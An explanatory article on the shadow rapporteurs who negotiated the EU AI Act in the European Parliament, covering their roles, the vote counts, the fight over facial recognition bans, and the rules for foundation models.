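# The shadow rapporteurs who negotiated the EU AI Act in the European Parliament, 2021–2024

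## Who the shadow rapporteurs were and what they did

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where member-state governments sit, then had to agree on a text. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in political groups of like-minded national parties. Between 2021 and 2024 there were seven: the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew, the Greens/EFA, the conservative ECR, the nationalist-right Identity and Democracy (ID) and The Left. For each bill, a rapporteur drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiations, while the other groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the bill and negotiate on their behalf. The AI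 Act had two rapporteurs, the Italian Brando Benifei (S&D) and the Romanian Dragoș Tudorache (Renew), and twelve shadows.

Much of their bargaining was over which tier of the law each use of AI belonged in. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing for Parliament's research service, describes four tiers in the Commission's proposal. The first banned some uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The second covered high-risk systems, which were AI in products such as cars, toys and medical devices, or in eight sensitive areas that included hiring, education, policing and migration. These would stay legal if their providers met requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and cybersecurity, and most providers outside existing product-safety law could assess their own compliance.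 The third tier set only transparency requirements for chatbots and deepfakes, and the fourth left all other AI without new requirements. Rules for general-purpose models came later, during the negotiations.

### The job, step by step

Committees assign reports through a kind of auction. Each group has a coordinator in every committee, who receives points in proportion to the group's seats and uses them to bid for reports. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022), the Swedish version of the internal market committee's minutes for 25 January 2022, records that the Greens/EFA took an opinion on deforestation for one point and Renew took one on economic coercion by foreign states for half a point. Groups that do not win a report can still name a shadow rapporteur. According to EU Reporter, a news outlet, the coordinator can make that appointment and can also mobilise the group's members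 for important votes.

The shadow then speaks for the group on the bill. In January 2022 the internal market committee allowed only one speaker per group on each report, usually the shadow or a stand-in. The two EPP shadows, Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, spoke in the debate when the rapporteurs presented their draft on 11 May 2022. Voss warned against hindering the development of AI, and Clune wanted some of the definitions reworked, as reported in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

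Shadows then table amendments. Any committee member can do this, but the rapporteurs can learn from a shadow's amendments what the group is likely to ask for. The number varied widely. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on a site that logs parliamentary work, lists 363 amendments for Renew's shadow. Parltrack's *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 27 for one of the ECR's shadows. These counts are a poor guide to influence. The first of Hahn's amendments only adds a reference to an opinion of the European Central Bank, whereas two of Rooken's would have added emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to the list of banned uses.

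A committee cannot sensibly vote on thousands of competing amendments, so the rapporteurs and shadows meet in private to go through the bill and look for wording that enough groups can accept. The resulting compromise amendment replaces the competing versions. Shadows have the most influence in these meetings, because the rapporteurs need votes and each shadow can offer their group's. The meetings are also the least publicly documented part of the process. The two lead committees held a public discussion of the compromise amendments on 26 October 2022, and six of the shadows spoke. The discussion lasted 46 minutes, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022).

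After the full Parliament (the plenary) votes, the shadows join the trilogues, the closed talks with the Council and the Commission. Under a change to Parliament's rules reproduced by Parltrack, the rapporteur leads the negotiating team, a committee chair or vice-chair presides, and the team must include at least the shadows of every group. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that shadows were not originally part of the negotiating team, and that the rules still do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. Evidence of what any one shadow said there therefore comes mostly from later statements and press reports.

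A shadow rapporteur cannot veto a text, because the rapporteurs control the drafting and can build a majority from other groups. A shadow who dislikes the result can only threaten to withhold votes when the text comes back to Parliament. That threat is strong if the group is large and the majority thin, but it also depends on colleagues following the shadow's lead, which they do not always do. In the committee vote of May 2023, three of Renew's 17 voting members abstained, two of the EPP's 29 voted against and one abstained, and ID split, with four in favour and five abstaining.

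### Why the shadows arrived in two batches

For most of 2021 Parliament had not settled which committee would lead. The plenary referred the proposal to the internal market committee (IMCO) on 8 June. The civil liberties committee (LIBE) asked to share the work on equal terms, the legal affairs and industry committees challenged IMCO's lead, and the culture committee wanted a formal say too. In October Parliament's committee chairs recommended a joint procedure between IMCO and legal affairs, with LIBE in a lesser role. On 1 December the leaders of the political groups instead gave the bill to IMCO and LIBE jointly. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) put the dispute at seven months.

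Early lists of the negotiators are short because they predate LIBE's joint charge of the file. In November 2021, Madiega's briefing still described IMCO's lead as provisional, with Benifei as sole rapporteur and five shadows: Clune, Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak, Kosma Złotowski and Kateřina Konečná. ID had no shadow on the list. Once LIBE shared the lead, Tudorache became the second rapporteur and the groups quickly added shadows from LIBE. Voss, Petar Vitanov, Sergey Lagodinsky and Rooken all spoke at the first joint meeting on 25 January 2022, as did ID's Jean-Lin Lacapelle, according to the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish version of the minutes.

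The October recommendation would have produced a rather different team. The legal affairs committee, for which Voss wrote the opinion on the bill, would have been joint lead instead of LIBE, which deals with policing and fundamental rights and whose members would have contributed without leading.

### The roster

*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), an updated edition of the briefing, has the fullest official list and lists twelve shadows. Every group ended up with two negotiators. The S&D and Renew each had a rapporteur in one committee and a shadow in the other, and the remaining five groups had one shadow in each committee.

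| Name | Group | Country | National party | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deirdre Clune | EPP | Ireland | Fine Gael | IMCO |
| Axel Voss | EPP | Germany | Christian Democratic Union | LIBE |
| Petar Vitanov | S&D | Bulgaria | Bulgarian Socialist Party | LIBE |
| Svenja Hahn | Renew | Germany | Free Democratic Party | IMCO |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA | Netherlands | GroenLinks | IMCO |
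| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens/EFA | Germany | Alliance 90/The Greens | LIBE |
| Kosma Złotowski | ECR | Poland | Law and Justice | IMCO |
| Rob Rooken | ECR | Netherlands | JA21 | LIBE (inferred) |
| Jean-Lin Lacapelle | ID | France | National Rally | IMCO |
| Jaak Madison | ID | Estonia | Conservative People's Party | LIBE (inferred) |
| Kateřina Konečná | The Left | Czechia | Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia | IMCO |
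| Cornelia Ernst | The Left | Germany | Die Linke | LIBE |

Ernst was a full shadow rapporteur, though accounts of the negotiations often omit her. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022) for the joint meeting of 30 June 2022 records that she attended as a member of LIBE and spoke for The Left on behalf of both committees. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022) for the hearing of 21 March lists Konečná, her counterpart, as an IMCO speaker.

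Madison's role seems to have been nominal. The official list includes him, and Parltrack's *1 Shadow reports of Jaak MADISON related to 2021/0106(COD)* confirms that he was a shadow rapporteur but shows no speech or amendment under his name. He is also absent from the minutes of the four joint meetings of January, March, June and October 2022, and from the committee vote of May 2023. His place in LIBE is inferred from Lacapelle's in IMCO, and Rooken's is similarly inferred from Złotowski's.

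Lacapelle, an IMCO member, did somewhat more. He spoke at the first joint meeting but not at the other three, and he took part in the committee vote. There is much less evidence about his role than about those of Voss, Hahn or the two Greens.

Voss was both a shadow for the EPP and the rapporteur for the legal affairs committee's opinion, and on 30 June 2022 he spoke once in each capacity. Groups sent stand-ins to joint meetings, so not everyone who spoke at one was a shadow. Lena Düpont spoke for the EPP's LIBE side in March 2022 and Emil Radev did in October, but neither is on the official list of shadows.

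### From proposal to law

| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | | | |
| 1 December 2021 | Group leaders give IMCO and LIBE the joint lead | | | |
| 21 April 2022 | Rapporteurs' draft report becomes public | | | |
| June 2022 | About 3,300 amendments on the table | | | |
| 11 May 2023 | IMCO and LIBE adopt their report | 83 | 7 | 12 |
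| 14 June 2023 | Plenary adopts Parliament's negotiating position | 499 | 28 | 93 |
| December 2023 | Trilogue deal | | | |
| 13 March 2024 | Plenary adopts the final text | 523 | 46 | 49 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves it | | | |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the Official Journal | | | |

The shadow rapporteurs mattered most during the slowest stage, between the tabling of the amendments and the committee vote. It took almost eleven months, while the trilogues took about six. The total of 3,300 amendments includes roughly 300 from the rapporteurs' own draft, which is why Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported that MEPs had submitted "over 3,000". The joint meeting that considered the amendments in public, on 30 June 2022, lasted an hour.

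Between the two plenary votes, the number in favour rose by 24 and the number against by 18, while abstentions fell by 44. Turnout was almost the same (620 and 618), so many of those who abstained in June 2023 seem to have voted for or against the final text.

### Whose votes the rapporteurs needed

The committee vote gives the clearest picture of the bargaining position because the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists everyone who took part. The 102 participants included 29 from the EPP, 23 from the S&D, 17 from Renew, 11 from the Greens/EFA, 9 from ID, 6 from The Left, 5 from the ECR and 2 from no group. If nobody abstained, a majority required 52 votes.

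The rapporteurs' own groups had 40 votes between them. Adding the Greens made 51, one short. From there they had two realistic routes:

- With The Left as well, they had 57 and could do without the EPP, but six defections would sink them.
- With the EPP instead of the Greens and The Left, they had 69 and a comfortable margin.

They did not need the ECR or ID on either route, so those two groups' shadows had little bargaining power. Renew had much more. The EPP, ECR and ID had 43 votes without Renew and 60 with it, so Renew could usually decide questions that divided left from right. Hahn's views counted for more than the size of her group would suggest, especially where she and Tudorache disagreed.

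This assumes that each group voted as a bloc, but the groups were less unified than that. Abstentions also reduce the number of votes needed for a majority, since only votes for and against count. Twelve members abstained, so 46 votes would have been enough.

The balance of seats in the full Parliament was similar. It had 705 seats in mid-2023, so a majority of all members was 353. The S&D held roughly 143, Renew 101 and the Greens 72, or about 316 together. The Left's 37 or so would have brought them almost exactly to a majority. With the EPP's seats, around 177, the S&D and Renew would have had about 421.

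The rapporteurs could probably have passed a text narrowly without the EPP, but they wanted a larger majority. Shortly before the committee vote, they were stressing the need for a strong majority in plenary, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. That gave them reason to accommodate Voss and Clune on most of the bill, even though the EPP opposed the full ban on live facial recognition and the groups left that question out of their compromise.

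## Which uses of AI to ban, and the dispute over facial recognition

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that are illegal in the EU. The Commission's 2021 version covered only four: social scoring, live facial recognition by police, AI that manipulates people subliminally, and AI that exploits their age or disability in harmful ways. The legal term for live facial recognition is "real-time" remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their bodily traits, in practice mostly by comparing faces on camera with a database.

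The ban on live identification had three exceptions, and Rooken's amendments on Parltrack reproduce the original wording. Police could use it where strictly necessary to:

- search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- find or prosecute a suspect in a crime on the European arrest warrant list that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years

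A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use beforehand, although in an emergency police could seek approval during or after the operation. Each member state could decide whether to permit the exceptions. The Commission classed live identification by private companies, and identification from recordings ("post" identification) by anyone, as high-risk rather than proposing to ban them.

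Many MEPs wanted something stricter even before the groups had chosen all their negotiators. Petar Vitanov, later the S&D's shadow, had written a separate, non-binding report on AI in policing and criminal justice that called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Several amendments would have removed that call, according to *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021), an open letter to MEPs. Computer Weekly reported that MEPs rejected three amendments from the centre-right and passed the report by 377 votes to 248 in October 2021. That is about 60% in favour, almost the same as the split over the AI Act's ban in 2023.

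### From three exceptions to a full ban

The text the rapporteurs and shadows brought to the committees in May 2023 had none of the three exceptions, and its ban on live identification in public places applied to everyone, including companies. It also banned identification from recordings, unless a court had authorised it and police needed it to investigate a serious crime that had already taken place.

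The allowance for recordings was a concession to the EPP, probably made while the groups were still bargaining over the text that the committees adopted on 11 May. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* described the allowance as part of that text. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'* later dated the concession to after 11 May, the day the EPP lost a separate committee vote on live identification, but that seems to be wrong. If so, the other groups had reason to think that they had already made a concession in return for the EPP's cooperation.

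The negotiators also added four bans that the Commission had not proposed, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*:

- predictive policing, which estimates how likely someone is to commit an offence from a profile of them
- emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education
- biometric categorisation, which sorts people by sensitive characteristics such as gender, ethnicity or political orientation
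- untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases

The negotiators widened the ban on social scoring to include companies, but dropped a ban on AI for the general monitoring of private communications after the EPP opposed it. *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), by the digital rights network EDRi, still called the outcome the biggest achievement of a campaign supported by eighty organisations and a quarter of a million people. EDRi specified that Parliament had voted to ban "most" public mass surveillance uses of biometrics, since police could still search recordings with a court's permission.

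### What each negotiator wanted

The best single source on the negotiators' views is the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), the verbatim record of the debate on 13 June, the day before the plenary vote. Hahn, van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and Vitanov all spoke for the ban, though their reasons differed slightly.

Hahn thought the risk lay in how people use a technology. She found facial recognition very practical for unlocking a phone, but said that using it for surveillance in public was something known from China and had no place in the EU. In the same speech she warned against fantasies of overregulation, so she favoured both a strict ban on surveillance and light rules for industry. Van Sparrentak asked whether people should be able to walk down the street without governments and companies knowing where they are. She also wanted to ban emotion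 recognition and systems that claim to detect gender or sexuality. Lagodinsky was scathing about systems that claim to tell whether Manfred Weber, the EPP's leader, is happy or cross, or to read sexual orientation from someone's expression.

Vitanov doubted that the technology could do what its supporters wanted. He told MEPs about a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers had got past an AI system for detecting people, some by somersaulting for 300 metres, others by hiding in cardboard boxes and one by looking like a tree. He concluded that people who want to hide will find a way, while innocent people suffer. The story supports this only loosely, because that system failed to detect people, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. His stronger argument was that a system with racially biased results is flawed whoever uses it, including a democratic government.

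Rooken went further than any of these four. His amendments deleted the word "real-time", so that the ban would also cover recordings, and removed every exception and the rules for authorising them. He also wanted to stop police from using private biometric databases, and to ban emotion recognition everywhere, whereas the compromise banned it in four settings. In the debate he argued that exceptions always expand, starting with terrorists and missing children, then extending to serious crime and other suspects, until everyone is under surveillance. This put him at odds with much of the right. He told the chamber that he usually votes against EU legislation but supported this bill, and he had voted for it in committee even though it let police search recordings.

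Ernst, from the opposite end of the chamber, made almost the same demand as Rooken: a complete ban on facial recognition, both live and retrospective. But she drew a different conclusion about the bill and voted against it in committee, as did Konečná. Ernst also said The Left would not support any regulation that helped perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. Konečná's speech in June was about AI in education and at work and did not mention facial recognition, but in the debate of March 2024 she said the law should definitely have banned the biometric tracking of citizens.

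Złotowski's position was in between. Parltrack's *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes two that he tabled in the legal affairs committee in March 2022. One deleted the exception for crime suspects, and the other added an exception for missing persons, especially minors and people whose medical conditions affect their memory or communication. He would therefore have let police use live identification to find vulnerable people but not to catch suspects. His June speech was mainly about balancing consumer protection against the burden on small companies, and he did not return to live identification. The ECR had two negotiators with different positions on the most contested article in the bill.

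ID's position is harder to establish. Anders Vistisen, who was not a shadow, spoke for the group in June and did not mention facial recognition. His colleague Alessandro Panza urged Parliament not to be afraid of using AI against terrorism. In March 2024, Lacapelle said that ID's work had helped to secure police use of AI to search for abduction victims, investigate possible Islamist attacks and combat child sexual abuse material. But the Commission had proposed exceptions for missing children and terrorism in 2021, and the EPP had campaigned for them most visibly, so ID probably did not make much difference.

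The EPP's shadow rapporteurs left the subject to others. Voss asked in his speech for technical standards, fewer overlaps with other digital laws and relief for small firms. Clune spoke about innovation and foundation models, and said of bans only that systems posing an unacceptable risk would be illegal.

### The case for exceptions and the case against

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, made the main case for exceptions. He said that among abducted children who do not survive, 76% die within three hours of disappearing. By this argument, searching recordings after a crime, with a court order, could come too late for a child abducted that morning. Lenaers also pointed out that his group was asking for little more than the Commission had proposed.

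Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens/EFA group, replied that the exceptions were an illusion because courts always have thousands of people on wanted lists. Police would therefore always have a reason to keep the cameras running, and the system has to scan everybody who walks past to find one wanted person. He added that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist and that up to 99% of its alerts were false.

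EPP members answered that courts would keep the exceptions narrow. The Polish member Krzysztof Hetman wanted the exceptions to apply only on the decision of an independent court. Javier Zarzalejos, from Spain, complained that opponents kept bringing up China to silence legitimate security concerns, when the proposal was about European states under the rule of law. Lagodinsky countered with the example of Russia, where police had used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro and arrest them for political reasons. He noted that those arrests had also rested on criminal law.

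Neither side offered evidence of how often live identification finds a missing child or stops an attack in time. Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters in abductions, but not that live identification would make searches faster. Breyer's figure for false alerts would vary greatly with the system and how police set it up. Without such evidence, the choice depended largely on how far MEPs trusted police and courts to keep the exceptions narrow.

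### The votes of May and June 2023

On 11 May the committees held a separate vote on the ban, and Agence Europe put the result at 58 in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. Parliament's roll call covers only the final vote on the whole report, so these figures cannot be checked against it. They may be slightly off, because they add up to 104 when 102 members took part in the final vote, and Agence Europe also overcounted the votes for the whole report by one.

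The rapporteurs had expected a close result, but most EPP members appear not to have voted against the ban, even though their group opposed it. The figures are approximate, but the EPP had 29 members in the final vote, and if the number was similar for the vote on the ban, at least 19 of them must have abstained or supported it.

In the week before the plenary vote, the EPP tabled amendments to restore exceptions for missing people, terrorist attacks and suspects wanted for serious crimes. It also argued, in a proposed recital (an explanatory paragraph with no binding force of its own), that the benefits of live identification could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. Agence Europe reported that the move came as a surprise within Parliament.

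On 14 June Parliament kept the ban by 335 votes to 235, as Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) reported in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. It rejected the EPP's recital by 327 votes to 233, and it also rejected the group's other amendments on the subject. The EPP held about 177 seats, so at least 58 of the 235 votes against the ban came from outside the group.

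Neither the debate nor the press reports make clear how Voss and Clune voted on the exceptions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists the separate votes on Article 5 without names or totals. The defeat did not turn the EPP against the whole bill, which passed easily later in the same session.

### Whether the EPP broke a deal

In the June debate, Vitanov accused the EPP of watering down the groups' committee agreement until the bans became meaningless. Lagodinsky said that the groups had made a good compromise and that the EPP should respect it. He then asked Andreas Schwab, a senior German EPP member, whether it was right to stab the EPP's own negotiators in the back.

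Schwab denied it. He said the EPP still wanted to ban total surveillance and had asked for separate votes only on missing children and terrorism. It had done the same in committee, so its position had been clear from the start. Many MEPs well beyond the EPP shared its concerns. Schwab had abstained when the committees adopted the report.

He was right about the committee stage, where the groups had held a separate vote on this question, and right that the EPP had allies elsewhere. But the amendments covered suspects as well as the two cases he mentioned, and by June the EPP had already lost its separate vote. Tabling new amendments to replace part of an agreed text also goes further than asking for a separate vote on it.

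The groups negotiated the agreement in private, so it is uncertain whether it allowed a second attempt in plenary. Benifei clearly thought it did not. He told reporters after the vote that the amendments went against the committee compromise, and that "it's better to respect pacts". He also expected the EPP to be constructive in the trilogues, where Parliament would need to present a united position on the ban.

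### What survived in the final Act

The member states, like the Commission, wanted exceptions for the police, and the December 2023 deal restored those exceptions. Parliament kept most of its other bans, but in narrower form.

| Use of AI | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Full ban, for all users | Ban for police, with three narrower exceptions |
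| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, except for serious past crimes and with a court's authorisation | High-risk, with authorisation for most police searches |
| Predictive policing of individuals | High-risk | Ban | Ban only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk in policing and migration, otherwise transparency rules | Ban in policing, border management, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
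| Biometric categorisation | Transparency rules | Ban for sensitive characteristics | Ban for a shorter list of characteristics, with an exemption for labelling lawfully acquired data |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | No ban | Ban | Ban |

The final text on live identification is much closer to the amendments Parliament rejected by 100 votes than to the position it adopted. Police can use it to search for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and for missing persons of any age. They can also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in sixteen listed types of crime, including murder, rape and terrorism, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The Commission had proposed three years and a list twice as long. Złotowski had wanted to add missing persons and remove suspects. The final text made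 only the first change, and there is no evidence that his amendment was the reason.

Parliament did obtain more safeguards. Before using a system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A version discussed during the trilogues allowed 48 hours, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade off for prohibitions*. The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law to permit them, so a state without such a law keeps the full ban on police use.

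Parliament conceded more on recordings. Its version would have let police search them with facial recognition only for a serious crime and with a court order. The final Act allows searches connected to any specific offence and lets an administrative authority approve them. Police need no approval to identify a suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the crime. The Act bans untargeted searches with no link to an offence, the threat of one or a missing person. Parliament's ban on live identification would also have covered companies, which instead fall under the Act's high-risk rules and data protection law.

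The legislators allowed facial recognition but accepted much of the case against it. In Recital 32 they acknowledged that inaccurate systems can produce results biased by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and that live use leaves little opportunity to check or correct a match.

Lagodinsky defended the outcome in the debate of 12 March 2024, according to the European Parliament's record. He said the law was weaker than Parliament had wanted and he would have loved a complete ban on facial recognition, but the law was much better than no regulation. He also claimed that it made indiscriminate mass surveillance impossible. Breyer, from the same group, told the chamber that the Act meticulously regulated how to introduce a high-tech surveillance state. Their disagreement depends on what counts as indiscriminate, because the Act limits whom police may look for, but police using a camera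 to find one person still scan every face that passes it.

Ernst thought that a long list of exceptions had left the ban with little effect, and Konečná rejected the text because it permitted biometric tracking. Ernst also objected that the Act contained no bans on AI in migration and border control. In the same debate, Lacapelle was glad that the left had failed to ban systems that forecast irregular border crossings.

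## Rules for foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was high-risk because its provider intended it for hiring. Foundation models did not fit this scheme. They are trained on broad data, and other companies can adapt them to many tasks, so their developers may have no particular use in mind.

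### Why the subject came late

The rapporteurs did not fill this gap at first. None of the amendments in their 161-page *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022), dated 20 April, dealt with general-purpose AI, as the think tank Open Future noted. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, on 30 November 2022. Tudorache later told MEPs that generative AI "took me by surprise and by storm".

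A few members had already raised the subject, and the ECR's members wanted light duties for developers. In March 2022 Złotowski tabled an amendment in the legal affairs committee under which general-purpose systems would not count as having an intended purpose, according to Parltrack. His ECR colleague Adam Bielan tabled the same wording in the lead committees that June. Parltrack's *93 Amendments of Adam BIELAN related to 2021/0106(COD)* also includes a recital in which suppliers of general-purpose AI "should cooperate, as appropriate" with companies that build on it. Under these amendments, a company that turned someone else's model into a hiring tool would have carried most of the legal duties, and the model's developer very few.

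### The call for a world summit

By the following spring, both ECR shadows had publicly backed rules for the models themselves. In an open letter from the European Parliament (2023), twelve MEPs promised "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on very powerful AI. Agence Europe dated the letter to 17 April.

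The signatories were the two rapporteurs, eight of the twelve shadows (Voss, Clune, Vitanov, Hahn, Lagodinsky, van Sparrentak, Złotowski and Rooken), and Eva Maydell and Marcel Kolaja, who had written opinions on the bill for other committees. No one from ID or The Left signed.

The MEPs were responding to an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. They shared some of its concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", and they did not ask for a pause. The British government hosted the first summit of this kind at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

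The negotiators were already working on some of the promised tailored rules. Their draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), is dated three days before the appeal.

### What Parliament adopted

The draft became Article 28b of the position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It applied to every foundation model, including open-source ones. Before releasing a model, its provider had to:

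- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any that remained
- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks on their sources and possible biases
- test the model for qualities such as predictability, safety and cybersecurity
- reduce energy use and waste, and make it possible to measure and log the model's consumption
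- write documentation and instructions for companies building on the model
- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative AI also had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Agence Europe reported that fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

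The labelling duty covered telling people that they were talking to a chatbot, but it did not explicitly require marking pictures so that others could recognise them as artificial. Benifei thought the text already implied such marking, though he said the trilogues would have to make it clearer.

The April draft would have required providers to carry out "know your business customer" checks, which included collecting a copy of an identity document from each company that built on their model, and to report serious incidents. The adopted article dropped both requirements and added the energy duty. The draft had also required providers to involve independent experts in risk assessment, while the article gave this only as an example of an appropriate method.

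### Where the negotiators agreed

Hahn and van Sparrentak both supported the article, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the June debate, recorded by the European Parliament, Hahn said the negotiators had chosen quality standards for general-purpose and generative AI instead of bans or a high-risk label. Van Sparrentak welcomed legal limits on large models such as ChatGPT in place of self-regulation, and also wanted mandatory environmental standards for them. The energy duty partly met this demand, though it is unclear which negotiator proposed it. Both could present the article as a success because it was lighter than the high-risk rules and stricter than a voluntary code.

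Clune called transparency "the absolute minimum". She said people had to know when the content they were looking at was not made by a human, and developers had to tell companies using their large models how those models were built and trained. Her EPP colleague Tom Vandenkendelaere described generative AI as an intermediate category, with extra transparency duties but no automatic high-risk label.

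In his speech, Voss complained that the bill as a whole was still unbalanced and that fear had driven many of the proposals in it, but he did not mention foundation models. The best evidence of his view on them is two documents he signed, the April appeal for tailored rules and a protest two years later against weakening those rules. He seems to have accepted binding duties for the largest models while wanting fewer burdens on smaller companies.

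It is unclear whether Konečná or ID's shadows proposed anything on the subject. Konečná told the chamber she could not support the bill unless The Left's amendments were accepted, but she did not mention foundation models. Anders Vistisen, speaking for ID, considered concern about deepfakes justified and was open to regulation, but worried that tough rules would lead technology companies to censor their users.

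Tudorache claimed in the same debate that there was "overwhelming consensus among all political groups on these rules". That was true of the EPP, S&D, Renew, Greens/EFA and ECR, which held well over two-thirds of the seats and whose shadows had all signed the April appeal. The only evidence that ID and The Left agreed is that they did not object. Parliament's position passed by a large majority, but members were voting on the whole bill, so the result does not show how many supported these rules in particular.

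### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

Governments put up stronger opposition. In autumn 2023 Spain, negotiating for the Council, was working on a tiered approach with stricter rules for more powerful models. The talks had progressed before France, Germany and Italy opposed this approach in November, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Companies would publish technical data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

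Germany, France and Italy mainly argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. The Commission's original proposal had followed similar logic. But Parliament's negotiators had already departed from it in their April draft, because a company that builds on a foundation model has no control over how the developer made it. The company may be unable to find or fix a fault in the training data.

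The governments also disliked an earlier idea of binding only the major providers, most of them American. According to The Decoder, they worried that this could reduce trust in smaller European companies. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the governments' position to pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.

Silicon UK reported that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in protest in mid-November. Both rapporteurs had ruled out relying on self-regulation in June, when Tudorache said that hoping companies would regulate themselves was not enough and Benifei said voluntary efforts must not replace binding rules. The dispute also set two of the shadow rapporteurs, Hahn and Lagodinsky, against a German government that included their own parties, the Free Democrats and the Greens.

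The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. In December the negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties, with codes of practice to fill in the detail.

### The two tiers in the final Act

The final law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". To qualify, a model must be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A model with at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) that was trained on a large amount of data will usually qualify. The duties generally fall on the developer, even one based outside the EU, as RAND explains in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*.

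| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | All foundation models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Training data | Governance duties for all; summary of copyrighted material for generative AI | Public summary of training content and a copyright policy for all |
| Energy | Reduce use and log consumption | Document known or estimated consumption |
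| Registration | All models, in an EU database | Notice to the Commission for models with systemic risk |
| Generated content | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Also mark content in a machine-readable way |
| Serious incidents | No duty in Article 28b | Reporting for models with systemic risk |
| Open-source models | Same duties as others | Exempt from some documentation, unless they pose systemic risk |
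| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Parliament's largest concession was on risk assessment, which the final law does not require of most providers. The law is stricter than Article 28b on several other points. For instance, the summary of training content covers more than copyrighted works, and the fines are higher.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or fragment of a word, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore need:

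6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Developers of models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations have only the basic duties. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the stricter tier applies. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, training would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

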